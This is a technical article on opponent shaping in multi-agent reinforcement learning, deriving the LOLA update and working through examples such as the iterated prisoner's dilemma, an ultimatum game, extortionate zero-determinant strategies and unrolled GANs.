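# Opponent shaping: training an agent through a model of how other agents learn

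## What happens when several agents learn at once

Opponent shaping is a family of machine-learning methods for agents that train alongside other learning agents. An ordinary agent adjusts its behaviour to do well against the others as they currently play. A shaper also predicts how its behaviour will change what the others learn, and it chooses behaviour that steers their learning to its own advantage. The idea comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that improve by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers have tested it mostly on small games from game theory. They use "opponent" for any other agent in the interaction, including partners and people.

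Opponent shaping addresses a weakness in standard learning algorithms, which assume that the environment stays fixed while the agent learns. When two agents learn together, each is part of the other's environment, so each agent's environment changes whenever the other updates.

### Differentiable games and the naive learner

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities. Its parameters θ are a list of numbers that determine the policy, such as a handful of probabilities in a small game or the many weights of a neural network. The return V is the total reward the agent can expect, with later rewards usually discounted. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) defines a differentiable game as a set of players, each of which controls its own block of parameters and has a loss that depends smoothly on everyone's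 parameters. A loss L is the return with its sign reversed, L = −V, so minimising L maximises V. With two players, agent 1 can change only θ₁, but its return V₁(θ₁, θ₂) also depends on θ₂.

The standard way to improve is gradient ascent. The gradient ∇₁V₁ lists the slope of agent 1's return along each of its own parameters, and the agent takes a small step of size α uphill:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

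An agent that follows this rule is a naive learner. It treats the current value of θ₂ as a constant, although agent 2 is updating θ₂ at the same time.

Outside very small games nobody has a formula for V₁, so the agent estimates its gradient from play. A change in θ₁ leaves the reward for any given course of events alone and alters only how probable that course is. This gives the policy gradient, an identity that Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use in the form

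∇₁V₁ = E[ R₁(τ) ∇₁ log π₁(τ) ]

Here τ is one episode of play, R₁(τ) is agent 1's return in it, and π₁(τ) is the probability that agent 1's policy assigned to the actions it took. In practice, the agent plays a batch of episodes and, for each one, computes the parameter change that would make its actions more likely. It weights each change by the episode's return and averages the results. To reduce noise, implementations credit each action only with the rewards that came after it and subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected return. The opponent's policy affects which episodes occur, but the update treats the opponent's parameters as something agent 1 cannot influence.

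A game with two numbers shows what can go wrong. Player 1 controls x and has return V₁ = xy, while player 2 controls y and has return V₂ = −xy. The point (0, 0) is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can raise its own return by moving alone. The slopes are y for player 1 and −x for player 2, so one simultaneous naive step gives

(x, y) → (x + αy, y − αx)

Squaring and adding the new coordinates gives (1 + α²)(x² + y²). Each step runs at right angles to the line from the origin, so it always ends a little further out, and the players spiral away from the equilibrium. With α = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, and the distance itself doubles in about 140 steps. A smaller α slows the spiral but doesn't stop it. Both players compute their slopes correctly, but as Letcher and colleagues explain, the two slopes together are not the gradient of any single function, so the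 players are not jointly maximizing anything.

Changing the same example so that both players have the loss xy shows why Letcher and colleagues wanted a different target from Nash equilibrium. The origin is still a Nash equilibrium, but no one would want learning to stop there, because both players could lower their losses without limit by moving in opposite directions together. Their target is a stable fixed point, where every agent's own gradient is zero and the game's matrix of second derivatives is positive semi-definite. Roughly, this means that after a small displacement from the point, naive updates do not push further out. The origin of the spiralling game only just meets this condition. Updates near it push sideways, neither outward nor inward, but because each step has finite length, the players still move away from the origin.

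### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Spiralling is one way for joint learning to fail. Learners can also settle down in a place that is bad for all of them, and the standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect, with these payoffs (player 1's first):

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

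Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium in a single round. In the iterated version, the players meet repeatedly and can respond to earlier rounds, so many more equilibria exist, some of them cooperative.

Most work on shaping uses memory-one strategies, which look back a single round. Such a strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first). This restriction is less limiting than it seems, because Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a player with a longer memory gains nothing from it against a player with a shorter one. Two memory-one strategies also turn the game into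 a Markov chain over four outcomes, so the discounted return has an exact formula, V = sᵀ(I − γM)⁻¹r, where s is the vector of probabilities of the four outcomes in the opening round, M is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one outcome to another, r is the vector of payoffs and γ is the discount factor. Researchers can differentiate this formula directly and study a learning rule without sampling noise.

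Tit-for-tat is the memory-one strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Its five probabilities of cooperating are 1 at the start and then 1, 0, 1, 0. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, explain that it is popular because defectors cannot exploit it for long, it cooperates with other tit-for-tat players, it allows a return to cooperation after an accidental defection, and a partner can easily understand it. A partner also does better by always cooperating with it than by always defecting. At γ = 0.96, the discount factor that Foerster and colleagues used, a partner who always cooperates gets a discounted total of −25. One who always defects gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, for a discounted total of −48.

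Naive learners seldom learn to cooperate. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners 50 times with exact gradients, and the pairs ended with an average reward of −1.98 per round, almost exactly the −2 of mutual defection. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues trained ordinary policy-gradient agents from 100 random seeds, and 8% of the runs reached cooperative outcomes.

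Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give a short calculation that explains the drift. They describe cooperation as paying a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. The payoffs in the table fit this description with b = 2 and c = 1, once one subtracts 2 from everything. They also simplify the strategies to two numbers: p, the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the other defected. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly a player reciprocates. If player 1 cooperates in a share x₁ of rounds over the long run, player 2 cooperates in a share x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁, and player 1's average payoff, apart from the constant, is

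b x₂ − c x₁ = b q₂ + (b r₂ − c) x₁

More cooperation therefore raises the learner's payoff only if the partner's reciprocity r₂ exceeds c/b, which is one half for these payoffs. If the partner's p and q are drawn uniformly at random, this happens one time in eight. Otherwise, following the gradient makes the learner cooperate less whatever the other player did, and the partner's gradient usually has the same effect.

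For shaping, it matters more that the calculation holds r₂ fixed. If player 1 raised its reciprocity above one half, player 2's gradient would start to favour cooperation, and player 1 would benefit a few updates later. The naive gradient does not include that benefit, so a naive learner has no reason to raise its reciprocity in order to teach player 2 to cooperate.

Some groups of selfish learners avoid defection, though. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 gradient learners who all played one another. The population ended in unconditional defection when everyone had the same learning rate, but when the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, it ended near generous tit-for-tat, which almost always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. The slow learners still had high reciprocity after the fast ones had stopped forgiving, and this was enough to reverse the gradient. The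 effect depends on a large population, since groups of ten gave mixed results. The outcome also depends on the learning rule. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) analyses agents that adjust gradually towards a best reply. It proves that, for a certain range of discount factors, they reach grim trigger, a strategy that answers defection with lasting defection, from between one sixteenth and three quarters of the possible starting points. The pessimistic result is about pairs of gradient learners, the baseline in most shaping research.

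Matching pennies is one of two other games that recur in the experiments. Each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to show heads or tails with equal probability. In the repeated version, Foerster and colleagues' naive learners drifted into nearly deterministic play that their opponents could exploit, and their returns kept fluctuating.

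Lerer and Peysakhovich devised the Coin Game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating takes a series of moves. Two players, one red and one blue, move around a 5 × 5 grid and earn 1 point for any coin they reach, but when a player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Neural-network agents that each train on their own reward learn to take every coin they can, which leaves both with an average of zero points.

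### Steering a learner with a fixed strategy

A player can influence a learner without modelling its updates. Lerer and Peysakhovich built an approximate tit-for-tat for games like the Coin Game. Their agent first learns a cooperative policy and a selfish one. During play, it estimates how much its partner has gained by defecting. When its estimate of the total gain passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for long enough to cancel the gain. They then froze this agent and trained a new, selfish learner against it. The learner learned to cooperate, and both players earned more as a result. Learners trained against an unconditional cooperator or a pure defector learned to grab coins of either colour.

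Here the incentive produces a fair outcome. Press and Dyson showed that the same kind of incentive can also produce an unfair one. They used the conventional prisoner's dilemma payoffs, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. In their example, player X cooperates with probability 11/13 after CC, 1/2 after CD, 7/26 after DC and 0 after DD, where C means cooperate, D means defect, and X's move is written first.

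Suppose player Y always cooperates. Then only CC and DC can occur. X leaves CC with probability 2/13 and returns to it from DC with probability 7/26, so in the long run 7/11 of rounds are CC and 4/11 are DC. X averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11 points, about 3.73, and Y averages 21/11, about 1.91. X's surplus over the 1 point from mutual defection is 30/11, exactly three times Y's surplus of 10/11.

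The ratio holds whatever Y does. Press and Dyson derived this from a determinant that X can force to zero, hence their name "zero-determinant strategies", but a balancing argument gives the same result with less algebra. Over a long game, X must move into cooperation as often as out of it. Let v(CC) be the share of rounds that end in CC, and likewise for the other outcomes. Then

−(2/13) v(CC) − (1/2) v(CD) + (7/26) v(DC) + 0 · v(DD) = 0

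Multiplying by 26 turns the coefficients into −4, −13, 7 and 0. Now take X's surplus over mutual defection in each outcome and subtract three times Y's. For CC this gives 2 − 3 × 2 = −4, for CD it gives −1 − 3 × 4 = −13, for DC it gives 4 + 3 × 1 = 7, and for DD it gives 0. The numbers match, so the long-run averages must satisfy

(X's average − 1) = 3 × (Y's average − 1)

Y can only choose where on this line the two players end up. Whenever Y gains, X gains three times as much, and Y does best by cooperating fully.

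Press and Dyson called such strategies extortionate. X can choose a factor other than three, within limits, but as X raises it, Y's best score falls towards 1 and Y has less incentive to cooperate. A factor of one gives a fair split, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce it. When two extortioners play each other, the score relations they enforce can both hold only if each gets 1 point, the payoff for mutual defection.

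A naive learner fares badly against X, because following the gradient of its own return leads it towards the outcome that X prefers. Press and Dyson checked this numerically with an extortion factor of five. They let Y climb its gradient under ten different weightings of its parameters, and every run ended with Y cooperating fully, with payoffs of 3.94 for X and 1.59 for Y. They had no proof that this must always happen. A player who understands that X could change strategy can instead refuse, accept a loss, and wait for better terms, but people do not always do so. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human subjects played against computer strategies, and extortion earned more than a generous strategy when the game was long and the subjects knew that their opponent was a machine.

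### From forecasting the opponent to shaping it

An extortioner chooses its strategy in advance, using the algebra of one particular game. Opponent shaping aims for a learning rule that applies more generally. At each update, the rule computes how the agent's parameters will affect the opponent's next update and includes that effect in the agent's gradient. Two earlier methods came close to this.

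Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, had each agent forecast the other's next step and respond to the forecast. Agent 1 computes its slope at θ₂ + Δθ₂ instead of at θ₂, where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂ is the naive step it expects from agent 2. The look-ahead rate η is the step size that agent 1 assumes agent 2 will use. In the xy game, player 1 expects y to become y − ηx, so its slope changes from y to y − ηx. Player 2's changes from −x to −x − ηy. The added terms, −ηx and −ηy, pull each player towards zero. A joint step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by (1 − αη)² + α². When α and η are both 0.1, this factor is 0.9901, so the players spiral inward instead of outward.

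Zhang and Lesser proved that in two-player games with two actions each, the players' strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium if steps are infinitesimal and the look-ahead is short enough. This holds even if only one player forecasts. Plain gradient ascent has a weaker guarantee in these games, since the players' average payoffs converge to those of an equilibrium but their strategies may cycle forever.

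Their agent responds to the opponent's predicted step but does not try to change it. The update rule treats the forecast as a fixed number, even though it depends on agent 1's own parameters. Letcher and colleagues express this with a stop-gradient, which uses a quantity's value but treats it as a constant when differentiating. The machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch provide it as `stop_gradient` and `detach`. In the xy game, player 1's return after the forecast step is x(y − ηx). With a stop-gradient on the forecast, the slope is y − ηx, as above. Without it, the slope is y − 2ηx. The additional −ηx is the shaping term, which accounts for how moving x would alter player 2's step.

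In this small game, the shaping term only strengthens an existing tendency, but it makes a larger difference in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Letcher and colleagues found that agents mostly defect when they forecast their partners' learning without trying to shape it. This fits Wolfe and Plotkin's calculation that anticipating a partner's drift into defection gives an agent no reason to reciprocate.

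The method that differentiates through the opponent's learning came from image generation. A generative adversarial network has a generator, which produces artificial samples, and a discriminator, which estimates whether a sample is real. The two train against each other, and a common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of sample. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, traced the collapse to naive learning. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by producing only the sample that looks most real. The discriminator then learns to reject that sample, the generator switches to another, and the cycle repeats.

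Their remedy was to let the generator simulate K future updates of the discriminator and to train on the loss that would result. If f is the loss, θ_G the generator's parameters and θ_D(K) the discriminator's parameters after K simulated updates, the generator's gradient has two parts:

df/dθ_G = ∂f/∂θ_G + (∂f/∂θ_D(K)) · (dθ_D(K)/dθ_G)

Ordinary training uses only ∂f/∂θ_G. The product that follows it is a shaping term over K steps, which describes how the discriminator's learning would react to a change in the generator. Giving the discriminator K real updates before each generator update, as others had already proposed, does not add this term. The term also disappears if K is so large that the discriminator reaches its optimum, because small changes in its parameters then no longer affect the loss.

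Metz and colleagues tested the method on data made of eight clusters arranged in a circle. The ordinary generator moved from cluster to cluster and never covered more than one at a time, while one trained with ten steps of look-ahead covered all eight. On a harder data set with 1,000 kinds of image, ten steps raised the average number of kinds produced from about 31 to about 327 when the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size. When it was half the generator's size, the gain was smaller, from 628 to 817, and a single step lowered the average to 524.

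Metz and colleagues credited the idea of differentiating through an opponent's optimisation to a 2008 work by Pearlmutter and Siskind. The version Metz and colleagues used needs a loss that is differentiable end to end. In reinforcement learning, an agent sees only sampled actions and rewards, and usually has no access to its opponent's parameters. Foerster and colleagues developed learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) for this setting. LOLA differentiates through a single naive learning step by the opponent.

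## Deriving the update that looks one learning step ahead

A naive learner climbs V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its return against the opponent's current policy. A LOLA agent climbs its return against the policy that it expects the opponent to have after one more naive step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Agent 1's parameters enter this objective in two places. They determine how agent 1 plays, and they also affect Δθ₂, because the direction in which agent 2 can improve depends on what agent 1 does.

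### The three parts of the gradient

Foerster and colleagues first replaced the objective with a straight-line approximation, a first-order Taylor expansion, which is accurate when the predicted step is small:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The dot product multiplies each component of the predicted step by the slope of agent 1's return in that direction and adds the results. It is positive when the opponent's predicted step helps agent 1.

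Both factors in the dot product depend on θ₁, so the product rule splits its derivative in two. The whole gradient then has three parts:

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₁∇₂V₁) ∇₂V₂ + η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁

∇₁∇₂V is a matrix of mixed second derivatives, with a row for each parameter of agent 1 and a column for each parameter of agent 2. Each entry measures how much a small change in one of agent 1's parameters alters the slope of V along one of agent 2's.

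The direct term, ∇₁V₁, is the naive gradient. The position term, η (∇₁∇₂V₁) ∇₂V₂, corrects that gradient for the opponent's predicted step, which changes the slope of agent 1's value. Using only these two terms gives Zhang and Lesser's method, now known as LookAhead, which predicts the opponent's step without shaping it.

The remaining part, η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁, is the shaping term. OpenAI's 2017 post announcing LOLA, *Learning to model other minds*, explains its two factors with agents named Alice and Bob. One factor, ∇₂V₁, measures how Alice's return depends on Bob's policy. The other, ∇₁∇₂V₂, measures how Bob's learning step depends on Alice's policy. Their product gives the direction in which changing Alice's policy would make Bob's next step more useful to her.

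The original LOLA update leaves out the position term:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α [∇₁V₁ + η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁]

Foerster and colleagues explained that LOLA focuses on shaping the direction of the opponent's learning, and they left the effect of the missing term to future work. Letcher and colleagues restored the term and later used it to make shaping stable. They also wrote the update for any number of players, where each additional opponent adds its own position and shaping terms.

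In code, the two versions differ by one stop-gradient. Both compute the scalar η ∇₂V₁ · ∇₂V₂ and use automatic differentiation to get its derivative with respect to θ₁. A stop-gradient on ∇₂V₁ leaves only the shaping term, and without it the derivative also includes the position term. Neither version has to store the full matrix of second derivatives.

To compute ∇₁∇₂V₂, a LOLA agent needs the opponent's parameters and payoffs, and the derivation holds only if the opponent learns by the assumed rule. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats these requirements as the main problem left unsolved by LOLA and its hand-derived successors. Its method learns an update rule that, once trained, uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs.

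### A proposer and a responder

A bargaining game with one parameter per player is small enough to work through by hand. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, use a version of the ultimatum game in which a proposer divides $10. The proposer can offer an even 5/5 split or an 8/2 split in its own favour. The responder always accepts the even split. If it refuses the uneven one, both players get nothing. Let f be the probability that the proposer is fair and a the probability that the responder accepts an unfair offer. The expected returns are

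proposer: V_P = 5f + 8(1 − f)a

responder: V_R = 5f + 2(1 − f)a

Both probabilities start at 0.5, and the probabilities themselves are the parameters.

A naive responder computes the slope of V_R in a, which is 2(1 − f), or 1 at the start. Accepting an unfair offer earns it two dollars instead of nothing, so it learns to accept more of them. The proposer's slope in f is 5 − 8a, which also equals 1 at the start. The proposer therefore becomes fairer at first, but once a passes 5/8, unfair offers earn it more and it becomes less fair. Two naive learners end with an 8/2 split that the responder always accepts.

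A responder that looks one step ahead predicts that the proposer will change f by Δf = η(5 − 8a), which is η at the starting point. If the responder treats this prediction as a fixed number, its slope becomes 2(1 − f − η) = 1 − 2η. Accepting unfair offers is worth slightly less because the responder expects fewer of them.

The shaping term is the product of two derivatives. The first is the derivative of the proposer's step, Δf = η(5 − 8a), with respect to a, which is −8η. The second is the derivative of V_R with respect to f, which measures the value of fairness to the responder and equals 5 − 2a = 4. Their product is −32η, so the full gradient is 1 − 2η − 32η = 1 − 34η.

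| How the responder learns | Slope in a | With η = 0.01 | With η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicts the proposer's step | 1 − 2η | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| Original LOLA (no position term) | 1 − 32η | 0.68 | −2.2 |
| All three terms | 1 − 34η | 0.66 | −2.4 |

When η is above 1/34 (about 0.029), the slope with all three terms is negative, and the responder learns to refuse unfair offers. Refusing costs it money now but makes fair offers more profitable for the proposer. The process then reinforces itself, because the proposer's slope towards fairness gets steeper as a falls, and refusals cost the responder less as f rises and unfair offers become rare. If the proposer is naive, the two end up splitting the money evenly, and the responder gets $5 instead of the $2 it would have got as a naive learner.

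Prediction alone never produces this result, because the slope 1 − 2η is negative only when η exceeds one half, and the proposer's predicted probability of being fair would then be greater than 1.

The threshold of 1/34 applies to the first step. A responder with a slightly lower η accepts more at first but can still start refusing later, because the proposer becomes fairer and the responder gains less by accepting. The threshold also reflects the fact that LOLA counts a refusal's effect on only the proposer's next update, although the refusal affects all later ones. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) calls this LOLA's "myopic perspective". The look-ahead rate need not match the opponent's real step size, and setting it higher gives the shaping term more weight.

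When Willi and colleagues had both players use the same algorithm in this game, every algorithm they tried settled on the unfair split at low look-ahead rates. At high rates, pairs of LOLA agents still failed to reach the fair split consistently. The same algebra suggests that this is because each player tries to train the other without accounting for the other doing the same. If the proposer also shapes, its starting slope in f is 1 − 16η, so when η is above 1/16 it becomes less fair in order to teach the responder to accept.

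### Differentiating exactly

The Taylor expansion treats agent 1's return as a straight line over the whole length of the opponent's predicted step. An implementation can avoid this by evaluating V₁ at the predicted position θ₂ + Δθ₂ and differentiating the whole expression. With θ₂′ = θ₂ + Δθ₂, the exact gradient is

∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂′) + η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂′)

where ∇₁∇₂V₂ still refers to the current parameters. The direct and position terms have merged into one slope, measured at the predicted position. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, prove that the same split into a direct part and a shaping part holds whenever an opponent has some internal state that changes by a differentiable rule. LOLA is the case where that state is the opponent's parameters. In their own method, the state is what other players believe about the shaper's hidden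 role in games such as Avalon. This takes only a few numbers per observer, while a neural network may have many thousands of weights.

In the bargaining game above, the two methods agree because V_R is a straight line in f. They give different results if the players adjust log-odds instead of probabilities, as they do in Willi and colleagues' version. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), which can be any number and is 0 when p is 0.5. From the same starting point with η = 10, the responder predicts that the proposer's log-odds will rise by 2.5, which takes f to about 0.92. The Taylor version extends the initial slope, which amounts to evaluating V_R at f = 1.125, although a probability can't exceed 1. Its gradient is −5.06, while the exact gradient is −1.36. Both point towards refusal, but the Taylor step is almost four times as long.

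In Willi and colleagues' experiments, such differences changed the outcome only in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and a crash is the worst result for both. At high look-ahead rates, agents using the Taylor version crashed and agents using the exact version swerved. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, also preferred exact differentiation because they found that it gave better and more consistent results and was easier to implement.

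The original LOLA paper used the expansion for a practical reason. When an agent estimates its gradient from sampled play, it treats the other player as part of the environment, so the standard estimate of agent 2's step has no explicit dependence on θ₁ for a program to differentiate. LOLA therefore used a second-order term derived by hand, which limited it to a single step of opponent learning. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) introduced an estimator that keeps the dependence, so a program can differentiate through several steps.

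Another weakness, which exact differentiation does not fix, is that the update's direction can depend on how the policy is parameterized. With all three terms, the responder's starting slope in log-odds is 1/4 − 17η/32, so it moves towards refusal only when η exceeds 8/17, sixteen times the earlier threshold of 1/34. At η = 0.1, with the same game and starting policies, a responder that adjusts its probability moves towards refusal, while one that adjusts its log-odds moves towards acceptance. A naive responder moves towards acceptance in both cases.

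Zhao and colleagues found the same sensitivity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory. They counted a run as a success if the agents earned more than 80% of the best joint reward and each cooperated with probability below 0.65 after the other had defected. When each policy was a table of five log-odds, LOLA with well-chosen settings succeeded in all 20 runs. They then changed the coordinates so that adjusting one number also shifted the log-odds in every other state. The agents could still represent every policy, but LOLA never succeeded. It also failed with neural-network policies when the gains from cooperating were small.

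### Why the shaping term favours reciprocity

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent needs a policy that responds to the other player, and a variant of Wolfe and Plotkin's calculation shows how the shaping term produces one. As before, p is the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and q is the probability of cooperating after the other player defected. The other player gains from cooperating only if the agent's reciprocity, p − q, exceeds one half.

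Suppose that both players start with p = q = 0.5, so that neither reciprocates at all. Differentiating the long-run average payoffs gives the following contributions to agent 1's gradient:

| Part of the gradient | Slope in p | Slope in q |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Position | +0.5η | −0.5η |
| Shaping | +2η | −2η |

The direct term lowers both p and q, which leads to unconditional defection. The shaping term has the same size for p and q but opposite signs. Raising p or lowering q makes agent 1's cooperation depend more on what the partner does, which weakens the partner's incentive to defect. In the original LOLA update, the slope in p becomes positive when η exceeds 1/4, while the slope in q stays negative. The agent then learns to cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection, which is tit-for-tat.

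The position term cannot do this alone. That would require η above 1, which would make the partner's predicted probabilities of cooperating negative. This is consistent with Letcher and colleagues' finding that LookAhead agents mostly defect.

The calculation also implies that LOLA agents will defect if the look-ahead rate is too low. Willi and colleagues observed this in the full game, where all the algorithms they compared ended in mutual defection at a look-ahead rate of 0.03. The exact threshold of 1/4 doesn't apply there, because their agents adjusted log-odds and discounted future rewards.

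### The original experiments

Foerster and colleagues released LOLA in 2017 and presented it at a conference in 2018. They first tested it on the iterated prisoner's dilemma and iterated matching pennies, using memory-one policies and discount factors of 0.96 and 0.9. They did 50 training runs per condition, with both agents in a run using the same learning rule. In one set of runs, the agents used exact derivatives from the formula for the discounted return, and in another they estimated them from batches of 4,000 simulated episodes.

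| | Naive, exact | LOLA, exact | Naive, sampled | LOLA, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: tit-for-tat | 20.8% | 81.0% | 20.0% | 66.4% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: average reward per round | −1.98 | −1.06 | −1.98 | −1.17 |
| Matching pennies: equilibrium play | 0.0% | 98.8% | 13.2% | 93.2% |
| Matching pennies: standard deviation of reward | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents using exact derivatives scored close to −1 per round, the payoff for full cooperation. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection that includes this case, the researchers were surprised that their agents rediscovered tit-for-tat.

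The tit-for-tat percentages probably measure how many states a pair treats as a tit-for-tat pair would, rather than how many pairs cooperate through tit-for-tat. If 20.8% of the naive pairs had cooperated that way, their average reward would have been about −1.8 instead of −1.98. A pair that always defects matches a tit-for-tat pair in one of the five states, the one that follows mutual defection, and would score exactly 20%. If so, 20% is the floor for the measure, and the average rewards are the clearer evidence.

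The matching pennies results are weaker evidence for shaping than they appear. In a two-player zero-sum game, V₂ = −V₁. When this is substituted into the formulas, two sign changes cancel and the position and shaping terms become identical. The original LOLA update, which drops the position term, is then the same as LookAhead. The experiment shows that looking ahead stops the cycling of naive learners, but an agent that only predicted its opponent's step would have done equally well. The two methods differ in the prisoner's dilemma, so that game can test the effect of shaping.

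Later groups repeated the prisoner's dilemma result. Letcher and colleagues ran 300 training runs with a look-ahead rate of 1, and their LOLA agents mostly played tit-for-tat, with average losses close to 1. The naive learners and two other recent algorithms mostly defected.

Shcherbinin and colleagues isolated the cause more directly with Meta-MAPG, a related method that accounts for several future updates. Its gradient contains the ordinary term, a term for the agent's influence on its own future learning, and a term for its influence on the other agents' learning. Adding only the own-learning term left the success rate in the prisoner's dilemma at 8%, the same as with ordinary policy gradients. The methods that included the term for other agents' learning succeeded in 32% to 37% of runs. In Stag Hunt, a coordination game where hunting stag together gives the highest reward but hunting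 hare alone is safer, the full method raised the share of starting points that led to cooperation from 27.0% to 42.6%.

Only the term for other agents' learning can move agents away from an equilibrium. At an equilibrium, each agent's own gradient is zero, so the own-learning term is zero too. The term for other agents' learning is generally not zero there, because an agent can still gain by changing what the others learn. This term can therefore move a pair of agents away from mutual defection, but it can also move them away from an equilibrium that both would want to keep.

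### Does shaping pay against other learners?

Two copies of LOLA do well together, but a designer also needs to know how LOLA fares against agents that learn in other ways. Foerster and colleagues ran a round-robin tournament in which every pair of algorithms played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds each. The entrants were LOLA with exact derivatives and four established algorithms:

- a naive Q-learner, which estimates the value of each of its own actions;
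- a joint-action Q-learner, which estimates values for combinations of both players' actions;
- policy hill-climbing, which gradually shifts probability towards the action that currently looks best;
- "Win or Learn Fast", which varies its learning rate according to whether it is winning or losing.

LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma but finished near the middle in matching pennies. None of these opponents followed the gradient step that LOLA assumes, so LOLA did well in the prisoner's dilemma despite at least some error in its model of the other learner.

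"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" also tests whether an agent can exploit LOLA by reasoning one level deeper. Second-order LOLA assumes that its opponent is an ordinary LOLA agent instead of a naive learner, and it needs third derivatives. The table gives the average reward per round for the agent named on the left, again in the prisoner's dilemma with exact derivatives.

| Agent | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
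|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 | not reported |

LOLA has the best result in every column. An agent facing a naive learner raises its reward from −1.99 to −1.28 by switching to LOLA. The naive learner gains less, from −1.99 to −1.54. If the opponent already uses LOLA, a naive learner can raise its reward from −1.54 to −1.04 by switching too, but then moving to second-order LOLA lowers it to −1.17.

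Foerster and colleagues concluded that both players have an incentive to use LOLA in this game and that higher-order versions bring no further gain. They suggested that a pair of LOLA agents might be a stable equilibrium among gradient-based learning rules, but did not claim to have proved it. They compared LOLA with only two alternatives, in a single game.

"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" also argues that because LOLA exploits naive learners, some other method should be able to exploit LOLA, unless LOLA is itself an equilibrium strategy. It proposes testing LOLA next against opponents that search globally instead of following local gradients. Later methods that learn to shape opponents over many updates did exploit LOLA.

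## Estimating the shaping effect from sampled play

The LOLA update needs the opponent's parameters and the derivatives of both players' returns. In larger games, an agent usually has only records of states, actions and rewards. The hardest part of the shaping term, η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁, to estimate from these records is the matrix ∇₁∇₂V₂, which describes how agent 1's parameters change the direction in which agent 2 learns.

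### Estimating a second derivative

The ordinary policy gradient weights each episode's return by the parameter change that would have made the agent's actions more likely. Foerster and colleagues extended this to the mixed second derivative:

∇₁∇₂V₂ = E[ R₂(τ) ∇₁ log π₁(τ) (∇₂ log π₂(τ))ᵀ ]

For each episode, agent 1 computes the change in its own parameters that would make its actions more likely, and the change in the opponent's parameters that would make the opponent's actions more likely. It multiplies every entry of the first change by every entry of the second to form a matrix, weights the matrix by the opponent's return, and averages the results over episodes. This estimate is correct on average because the players choose their actions independently in each state, so the probability of an episode splits into a factor that depends only on θ₁ and one that depends only on θ₂. In practice,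 the agent pairs each reward only with the actions that came before it or at the same time.

The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose two players repeat matching pennies, and each has a single parameter, the log-odds of showing heads. If both show heads half the time, the log-probability of each coin shown has a derivative of +1/2 or −1/2 with respect to that player's parameter. Over 100 rounds, the sum of a player's derivatives averages zero with a standard deviation of 5. The ordinary gradient multiplies the reward from round 100 by one player's sum, so its noise also has a standard deviation of 5. The second-derivative estimate multiplies the reward by both sums, which raises the standard deviation to 25. The true value for that round is only 1/4 in size, before discounting, so the agent would need about 10,000 episodes to bring the standard error down to that size.

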